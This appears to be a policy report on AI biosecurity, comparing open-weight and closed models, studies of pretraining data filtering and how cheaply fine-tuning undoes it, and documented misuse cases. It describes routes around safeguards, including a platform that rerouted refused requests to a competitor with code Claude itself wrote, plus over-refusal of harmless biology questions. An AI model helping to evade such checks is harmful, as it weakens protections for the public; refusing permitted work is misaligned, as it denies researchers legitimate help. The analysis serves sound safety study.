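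Two other pieces of evidence suggest that closed models had some lead in biology during 2026, though neither shows how long it will last. In April, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models and found it the best, or among the few best, on every test of expert knowledge. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could provide biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else came 11 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

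### Who can run the largest models?

Lag estimates use the best open-weight models, which are too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast gives its download size as about 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 12 of them. People often shrink models by storing each parameter less precisely, but Kimi K3's file already uses only about four and a half bits per parameter, so much more compression would probably make the answers worse.

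A person with a home computer can't run the strongest open-weight model but can run smaller ones. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on many personal computers. More than half of the models in the census came in a format intended for consumer hardware. Once altered, these small models refuse as little as large ones, but they usually know less and make more mistakes. The lag for someone who insists on complete privacy at home is therefore longer than four to seven months, perhaps much longer.

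Renting the hardware removes most of this obstacle. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or less than $2,000 for a 40-hour week. A university laboratory, a small company or a terrorist group with modest funds could easily afford that. Many individuals could pay for a week but not for months. Renting also leaves a payment record, although the cloud company does not normally look at what its customers do on the machines. The payment record may deter a cautious person acting alone, but would hardly deter a state that owns a data centre.

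Paying a company that already runs the model is cheaper still. The AI Security Institute estimated from the developers' advertised prices that one long cybersecurity exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Using such a service takes no technical skill beyond opening an account, but there is again an operator who can log requests, add a classifier and ban users.

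A hosting company that wants to block dangerous biology requests has few good tools. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of freely available safety filters on 73 biology problems, some harmless and some dangerous. The best filter was right 58% of the time, and most did no better than chance. A host could train a better filter, as Anthropic did, but a small company may lack the money and expertise.

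Some hosts may not want to block anything. *Guardrails Under Test* calls the size of a model like Kimi K3 a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone with enough hardware could run an altered copy in a permissive country and sell access to anyone. Customers would need neither hardware nor skill, though they would have to trust a stranger with their requests. Moonshot's licence gives it some influence over lawful hosts, but a host that ignores the law would probably ignore the licence too. According to TechInformed, certain businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while organisations that use the model only internally do not.

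Skill is a barrier mainly for people who want both privacy and a very large model. Running a model across a dozen or more chips takes an experienced engineer, and altering it without making it worse takes a different kind of expertise. A state can hire people with both skills, while a small group may have one capable member or may find someone else's altered version and instructions. A beginner can install a small model with ordinary software, but a small model is more likely to give wrong answers, and a beginner is less able to recognise them.

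These barriers are also likely to weaken as models become more efficient. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3, and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. Beam scored one percentage point higher than Kimi K3 on the test about human pathogens.

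## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of an open-weight model?

Open-weight models are getting cheaper to run privately, and removing their refusals already costs little. A developer's remaining option is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the published model never learns it.

Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing refusals, because the model has to learn much more. Suppose a model knows 10,000 relevant facts but refuses to state them. A few hundred examples of compliance may be enough to make it state all of them, including facts that none of the examples mentioned. If the model never learned the facts, the user has to find texts that contain them and teach it each one, or at least enough for it to work out the rest.

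### The Deep Ignorance study

Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, tested this idea with the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for technical terms from a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then determines which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

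The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the main training data. A milder version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it cut the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5%. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so the filter must also have removed many harmless papers. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* overstates the filter's precision when it says that only the relevant material was removed.

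Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test was seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

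The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology.

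An experiment at Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that removing texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. For example, a model that would have scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25% would instead score about 45%. The filtered model kept its useful abilities but evidently still knew a good deal about the filtered subjects.

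### How much further training did the models resist?

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo their own filter by fine-tuning the models on the scientific documents from which the word list came. In each step of fine-tuning, the model reads a batch of text and its weights change slightly. The researchers report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, the longest attack they tried. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

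The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no dangerous biology knowledge. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, and could remove a weaker safeguard this way without noticing.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false information about the removed subjects, but found no convincing benefit. The false texts often improved the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

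Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards but costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about $50 of rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues write that this much training is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Their study doesn't support a claim as strong as the one co-author Stephen Casper made in Oxford's announcement, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

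The researchers think finding good training texts may be the bigger obstacle. The collection they used, together with related collections and test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That is plausible for someone starting from nothing, but an attacker does not need to write test questions, and anyone can copy a collection once it is public. If the researchers are right, restoring a filtered model's knowledge depends mostly on knowing which documents to choose, and the same problem makes the published literature hard to use.

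### What can a filtered model do with a textbook?

Kim pointed out that a filtered model can still use material that someone gives it, so a user may not need to restore the missing knowledge. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions, based on summaries of biology papers, that a non-expert would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when they received the summary along with the question.

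Circuit breaking helped, as models that combined it with filtering often failed to give the answer even when the text they were given contained it. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied text containing the answer.

A person can use the textbook and open-weight routes together. The literature supplies the facts that a filtered model lacks, and the model can help the person understand and combine them. The person may recover much of what the developer tried to leave out, and can do so privately.

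O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the danger is limited, because a person who can search for the text could simply read it. This is convincing for their test questions, which anyone could answer from the summary, but less so for a long project. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could read everything they found, and still spent years turning it into a design. A model that compares 50 papers and explains where they disagree gives help that a search engine does not. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether filtered models can do this. A 6.9-billion-parameter model from 2025 would probably do it badly, but a current open-weight model would be much better at it.

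Filtering weakens recall, since the model can't state facts that were missing from its training data. It should also weaken selection. A model trained on little virology has a poor basis for recommending a paper, suggesting search terms or recognising that a later experiment contradicted an earlier one. This help could be a large part of a model's value to a beginner. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, having a model gave no advantage on the one task for which every participant had received the right paper. Someone using a filtered model has to get this help elsewhere, such as from a search engine, another model or their own training. An experienced virologist can do this much more easily than a beginner.

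A filtered model can still read and reason generally, but it probably loses some of its ability to troubleshoot. Many laboratory problems, such as contaminated cells or a badly measured liquid, have nothing to do with dangerous organisms, and a filter that removed advice about them would make the model useless to ordinary biologists. The three core tasks in the Active Site trial were of this kind. But if models troubleshoot well because they connect many scattered findings, as Götting of SecureBio believes, a filtered model should be worse at problems specific to the removed subjects.

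A closed model's ability to use supplied texts can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. This restriction wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because any user can connect it to any database.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Filtering has also become a common safeguard for specialised biological models. A protein language model trains on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of human text. It learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, and scientists can use it to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers left many viruses out of the training data for Evo 2 and ESM3, two well-known open biological models.

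Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, tested how well this works. They trained models of the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that ESM-2 models are by far the most common starting point for people who adapt an existing biological model, so the results are relevant to much of the field. The researchers trained some models on all the data and others without proteins from viruses that infect humans, without any viral proteins, or without viral proteins and their close relatives.

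Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with at least 35 million parameters worse at filling in viral sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering affected mutation prediction only in the two largest sizes. The researchers scored these predictions by how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models' scores improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral mutations.

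Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. The unfiltered models were also best at retroviruses, so their performance had further to fall there. An average over all viruses may therefore overstate how much a filter protects against a particular virus.

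The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. On average, models of every size caught up with their unfiltered equivalents, though they still scored slightly lower on a few tests. For most sizes, Maiwald and colleagues report the amount of computation this took, and the dollar figures below apply their assumptions about hardware and prices to all sizes.

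| Size of the filtered model | Cost of restoring its performance on viral sequences |
|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was tiny compared with what they regained. After further training on laboratory measurements, they performed almost exactly like models that had never been filtered.

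The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The filtered models lost ability on viral proteins but kept their other abilities, and undoing the filtering cost less than $80. The institute also notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. A safeguard that costs so little to undo is weak support for that decision.

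In the protein study, training on the missing material restored the models' performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that their language models substantially resisted such training. But both attacks cost less than $100 in computing, so the *Deep Ignorance* result does not show that a filter would withstand a larger attack. An attacker would also find the data for a protein model more easily, because most viral protein sequences are in public databases in a form that a model can train on. Texts for restoring a language model's knowledge may take more effort to choose.

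Larger models should cost more to restore. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold increase, raised the cost three- to sixfold. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a crude extrapolation from small protein models. It suggests that computing costs alone might put off some individuals but would not stop a well-funded group.

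The attacker also needs to know how to train a model, and AI is making this easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. It concludes that data filtering slows or deters such people but does not block them.

The study has some limits. The researchers trained each model only once, tested only one model design, which is relatively poor at viral proteins, and stopped training earlier than the original ESM-2 developers had. Longer training would probably have made the effect of filtering larger. They also measured predictions about proteins, which nobody can reliably convert into a risk of harm.

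### Removable modules and active suppression

A filter has to classify every document before training begins, and the model is trained on any dangerous text the filter misses. Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a company that wants a filtered model for the public and a full one for approved scientists has to train twice or add the missing material later. Rathi and Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that a developer could add the material back fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an outsider. The protein study gives some reason to doubt that it would be expensive for outsiders, at least with small models.

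Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training a single model with a small, removable module for each sensitive subject. Most of the team works at the research company AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared core learns from it only part of the time. The core always learns from ordinary text, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's specialist knowledge of virology.

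The team tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, which would have required five times as much computation to produce five versions.

The modular method did better than filtering when the team labelled only half of the training data, which is closer to what a developer would face in practice. The researchers measured what remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on the removed subjects equally well. That point came 60% of the way through training for the modular model and 85% for the filtered one, so filtering had removed much less. The 60% figure does not mean that the modular model kept 60% of its virology knowledge, because much of the skill in predicting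 a virology paper is general English. The team thinks that a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled texts on that subject, but has not confirmed this.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. As with a filtered model, users could still supply a paper containing the missing knowledge or try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge. The developer would also still have the full version, which somebody might steal.

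Another approach is to make the missing knowledge harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting them. With a model of 1 billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. A similar increase would raise the cost of the $50 attack to about $1,000. That is a large gain for a simple change, but $1,000 is still affordable, and the extra training would make no difference to someone who supplies the text directly.

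### Could a model work out what is missing?

A sufficiently capable model might infer the removed knowledge from the biology and chemistry that remain in its training data. If so, filtering would become less useful as models became more dangerous.

So far, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues have all found that filtering removes more of the targeted knowledge as models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models gain mostly general language skills from the removed texts, which a filtered model can learn from other texts, while larger models also gain specialist knowledge that the other texts don't contain.

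But the largest model in these studies had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The studies also mostly measured how well models predict text or proteins, not how well they reason through a problem over many steps. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation between modules would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

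The protein study also provides limited evidence that models can recover some lost ability from permitted data. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its mutation predictions for viral proteins improved from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead, so the missing data still mattered.

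How much a model can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. The result of a particular experiment is hard to deduce from general principles, which is why scientists had to run it, but a general strategy or an explanation of why a procedure failed may follow from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Some dangerous knowledge also overlaps so much with vaccine research and other useful work that it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

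Testing data filtering on the largest models would mean training the same model with and without the filter, which very few organisations can afford. Companies that already filter their data may have relevant evidence. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says its datasets and lists of dangerous topics went into the design of several models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that, by 2025, none of the leading developers they reviewed had disclosed precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

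## Who goes elsewhere when a model refuses, and what does the restriction still achieve?

A good substitute weakens a restriction only if people turn to it after a refusal. Researchers have hardly studied whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from misuse cases that AI companies chose to publish, from scientists' complaints, and from one economic study of how people choose between chatbots.

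### People who asked about weapons

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since OpenAI upgraded the chatbot the previous summer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that biology and counterterrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and thought some answers could be used in a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, and no US law required it to. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would also block health researchers.

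Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and it is unclear how many of them meant harm. CybersecAsia notes that the intent behind similar requests to other companies' chatbots is also unclear, and that some may have been attempts to test the safeguards. The episode is also better evidence that people want restricted information than that they look elsewhere when refused, since those who got a usable answer had no need to. We don't know what they did after losing their accounts.

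Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have managed equally well with a search engine, so the tracker doesn't show that AI caused those deaths. Court cases that mention AI also lag behind events by months or years, and they leave out any plot that never led to a charge.

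The variety of tools suggests that attackers use whatever tools are available and do not depend on one especially permissive model. Some may have switched after a model refused their request, but others may never have been refused.

### Five biological cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed public accounts of what users did after a model refused them. Five of its many cases involve scientists who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company says these users got around its ban on access from certain countries. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

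The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. It implied that civilians would do the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked refusals, and built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

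Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then wrote a test that failed whenever a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

A scientist using such a platform might never notice a refusal, so hardly anyone would give up because of one. The restriction then withholds only what Claude's answer would have added to the competitor's. Anthropic does not name the competitor or assess its answers, so how much that is remains unknown. The competitor's model may also have been closed, so this is not necessarily a case of people moving to open-weight models.

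In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these weak models gave mainly clerical help. It concludes that, because of its safeguards, the researcher got much less uplift than a stronger model would have given.

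That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the company's own estimate of the uplift. The case also shows that a company's older models can substitute for its newer ones. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, Sonnet 4 refused far fewer of the restricted requests than the newer Sonnet 4.6.

The classifiers did little or nothing in the other three cases. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. In the remaining two, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for therapeutic purposes, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these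 projects were outside that scope.

The classifiers blocked sensitive requests in the report's first two cases. In the others, Anthropic mostly noticed the work later and banned the accounts. The physician Céline Gounder therefore gives the classifiers too much credit when she summarises the report as saying that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats" (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

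It is unclear whether any of this was weapons research. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated programme would make its work look beneficial, and that the scientists might not know what the work was for. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The argument is historically sound, but it means innocent research and well-disguised weapons research would look the same in Anthropic's records. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

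In two of the report's cases on conventional weapons, the users had alternatives to Claude. A group in Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run offline without Claude. A military researcher in China ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected it to software for planning attacks on air defences. For people like these, losing access to Claude is an inconvenience, and they may have prepared for it.

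### Why nobody can count private use

All these cases became known because a company could read the requests. Nobody has a comparable record for models that people run themselves. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, explains that these models run without an internet connection and that their developers cannot monitor what users ask. Police might find traces on a seized computer, but only after the user has become a suspect for some other reason.

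The known examples are therefore mostly people's own statements about themselves. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit quoted in the story, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended a program for removing safeguards to another who wanted to make scam calls. Either could have been boasting or joking. Michigan Public also reports that a large public site lists over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Supply has grown rapidly, but many people download such models for harmless purposes, including pornography, security research and simulations of attacks for police training.

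Case counts are misleading because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Suppose that 100 people misuse closed models and 100 misuse open-weight models on their own computers. If investigators discover one in five of the first group and one in 50 of the second, the public record will contain 20 cases with closed models and two with open-weight ones. Open-weight models would then account for about 9% of recorded cases but half of the actual misuse.

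People who use an open-weight company's own service may not be using its model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It says DeepSeek did something similar. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, thought they were giving Kimi surveillance footage to analyse, but Anthropic could see the request. These are accusations against competitors, but if they are correct, some people who left a closed model for an open-weight company's service were still subject to Claude's safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring, unlike people who ran a downloaded model or used an honest host.

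### Researchers who get refused

The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak, but the claim has weak support. The article credits the Wall Street Journal with the news of Cisco's jailbreak tests but gives no clear source for the CDC claim.

There is also a reason to doubt the story. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, disabled its employees' access to Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". PYMNTS (2026) dates this to the beginning of March, before the outbreak. CDC scientists may have used personal accounts or regained access later, so the story could still be true. But if the ban was still in force, it kept far more of them from using Claude than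 any classifier did. KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* notes that staff and budget cuts had already reduced US public health capacity, so any lost help would have mattered more than usual.

A smaller incident from the same outbreak is easier to believe. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* describes how a forum user, pell, asked Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filter on Opus 4.7 paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4, one of the models the bird flu researcher used. Pell could get an answer without leaving Anthropic, but only from an older and weaker model.

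Other scientists have found alternatives outside the company. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked two Claude models and four open-weight models why a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes the remaining microbes easier to identify. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, graded their reports.

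| Model | Weights | Grade at "high" effort | Grade at "max" effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Refused | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 70% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 60% | 85% |

The whole comparison cost $4.59. The best DeepSeek report cost five cents and took less than four minutes, while the Opus 5 report cost $2.15. Constantinides and Quick conclude that the open-weight models answered as well as Opus in this one example, and that researchers whose field triggers Anthropic's classifier need a backup model.

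The practical advice is sensible, but one question and one judge cannot establish how the models compare in general. DeepSeek's grade changed by 25 points with the effort setting, so small differences between models mean little. None of the open-weight models beat Opus 5 at the setting they shared with it. The test also didn't measure how well these models would answer a dangerous question. It does show that a refusal can be worthless as a restriction, since the subject was harmless, the answer was available for a few cents, and Anthropic's own Opus 5 also gave it.

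A scientist who keeps looking will nearly always find a model that answers. *RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on 141 biology research prompts, ranging from harmless to dual-use. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company providing a model predicted how often it refused, but the developer's country did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's service. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 prompts that every model should have refused.

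Some annoyed users stay. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a subscriber who had been paying for about three years complains that ChatGPT blocks ordinary work in genomics and laboratory planning, and that the same thing had happened a year earlier. Users who left are less likely to post there, so such complaints cannot show how common leaving is.

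### Do refusals change which models people use?

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) comes closest to measuring this. It uses data from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models, and pick the one they prefer. Kireyev and Vitorino used these choices to estimate a discrete choice model, which describes statistically how people weigh the features of competing options. Here, users decide whether to make a risky request and which AI model would answer it best, taking into account that an AI model might refuse.

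Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for people with risky prompts, who could get a mediocre answer from an open model when a closed one refused. Kireyev and Vitorino then simulated different rules. If every developer had to refuse the same requests, closed models could gain market share, because open models would lose their one advantage with these users.

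This supports the idea that refusals move some people to open models, but it can't show how many would move in practice. A visitor to LMArena sees both answers at once and pays nothing for either. Someone who switches has to find another model, perhaps pay for or install it, and learn how to use it. That effort may be trivial for a programmer but enough to stop someone who is only mildly curious. "Risky" prompts also cover much more than weapons, and people who want an explicit story may behave differently from people planning an attack.

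### How much harm does a leaky restriction prevent?

The effect of substitution can be written as a simple formula:

harm prevented = N · b · (s₀ − Σ rᵢsᵢ)

Here N is the number of people who try to use the model for a harmful project, and b is the share whom the restriction blocks. Each blocked person would have succeeded with probability s₀ if the model had helped. After being blocked, a share rᵢ moves to route i, such as textbooks or an open-weight model, and succeeds there with probability sᵢ, while the rest give up. Σ means adding up rᵢsᵢ for all routes. "Harm" is the number of successful projects, so a small poisoning counts the same as a pandemic.

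In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a model for restricted help, the restriction blocks 90% of them, and those who get the help have a 2% chance of success. Of the 900 blocked people, half give up, 30% use textbooks with a 1% chance of success, and 20% use an open-weight model with a 1.8% chance. The average chance for a blocked person is then 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 1.8% = 0.66%, so the restriction prevents 900 × (2% − 0.66%), or about 12 successes. It would have prevented 18 if all 900 had given up, and only 1.8 if they had all moved to the open-weight model.

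With these figures, the number of people who give up matters much more than the quality of the substitute. If the open-weight model became just as good as the closed one, the restriction would still prevent 11.7 successes. But if nobody gave up, and 60% used textbooks and 40% the original open-weight model, it would prevent about six. Debates about restrictions mostly concern how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which affects sᵢ. No study has followed refused users to see what they do, so rᵢ remains almost entirely uncertain.

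The formula can also give a negative result, which means the refusal makes success more likely. This can happen if a refused person finds a source that works better than the restricted model, perhaps because the model would have given confident but wrong advice.

Applying the average chance of success to everyone can make a restriction look much more effective than it is, because the people who give up are probably not typical. Suppose 900 of the thousand people are casual, with a 1% chance of success, and 100 are committed, with an 11% chance, so the overall chance is still 2%. The restriction blocks 90% of each group. All the blocked casual people give up, while all the blocked committed people move to an open-weight model that is 90% as useful to them.

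Only a tenth of the blocked people have moved to the open-weight model, but they are the committed ones, whose real chance of success with it is 9.9%. The formula then gives 9.1 prevented successes. Using the average chance of 1.8% would wrongly raise that figure to 16.4. The formula works only if sᵢ describes the people who actually take that route. An average would understate the chances of people like the scientists in Anthropic's cases, who have laboratories and state funding.

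### What happens to monitoring when people leave?

If an operator's model answers a harmful request, the operator may still notice and intervene, but it can't do so once the user has moved to a private model. If the operator would have stopped a share d of the people who would otherwise succeed with its model, the formula becomes N · b · (s₀(1 − d) − Σ rᵢsᵢ). The table reuses the invented figures, first without monitoring (d = 0) and then with d = 0.3.

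| What the 900 blocked people do | Successes prevented, no monitoring | Successes prevented, if monitoring would have stopped 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 18 | 12.6 |
| Half give up, 30% use textbooks, 20% an open-weight model | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| 60% use textbooks, 40% an open-weight model | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| All use an open-weight model | 1.8 | −3.6 |

In the last row, the restriction does more harm than good because it makes everyone switch to an unmonitored substitute that works nearly as well. With these figures, this is true whenever monitoring would have stopped more than 10% of those users.

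A 30% success rate for monitoring may be far too optimistic, because monitoring can detect a person without stopping them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected an account in June 2025 and that the company banned its owner without referring her to the police. Canadian police later alleged that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. The ban did not prevent the attack, and we cannot know whether a referral would have. OpenAI also did not tell authorities about the weapons questions that the Wall Street Journal reported. If companies only close accounts, people who stay with a closed model are barely easier to stop than people who go elsewhere.

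The example exaggerates the loss in another way, because an operator has usually seen at least one request before it refuses. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya platform started with a grant application that its classifier had blocked. A refusal can therefore help an operator find a user, if somebody investigates before the user disappears.

Users sometimes keep using a model after it refuses a request, and reveal more about what they are doing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers*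 (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to the campaign. If this person had used only a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen any of these requests.

### Evidence from other kinds of restriction

Nobody has measured how many refused users give up, so the best guide is studies of other restrictions. The most famous is about household gas in Britain. In the early 1960s, most homes used gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide, and gas poisoning accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then switched to less poisonous gas and later to natural gas, mainly for economic reasons. In a 1988 study, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew found that annual suicides fell about 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Few people seem to have turned to another method.

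The gas study is strong evidence that people who want to do something will not always find another way. Other methods were available throughout, and most people did not use them. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about poison in a moment of anger might not look elsewhere after a refusal.

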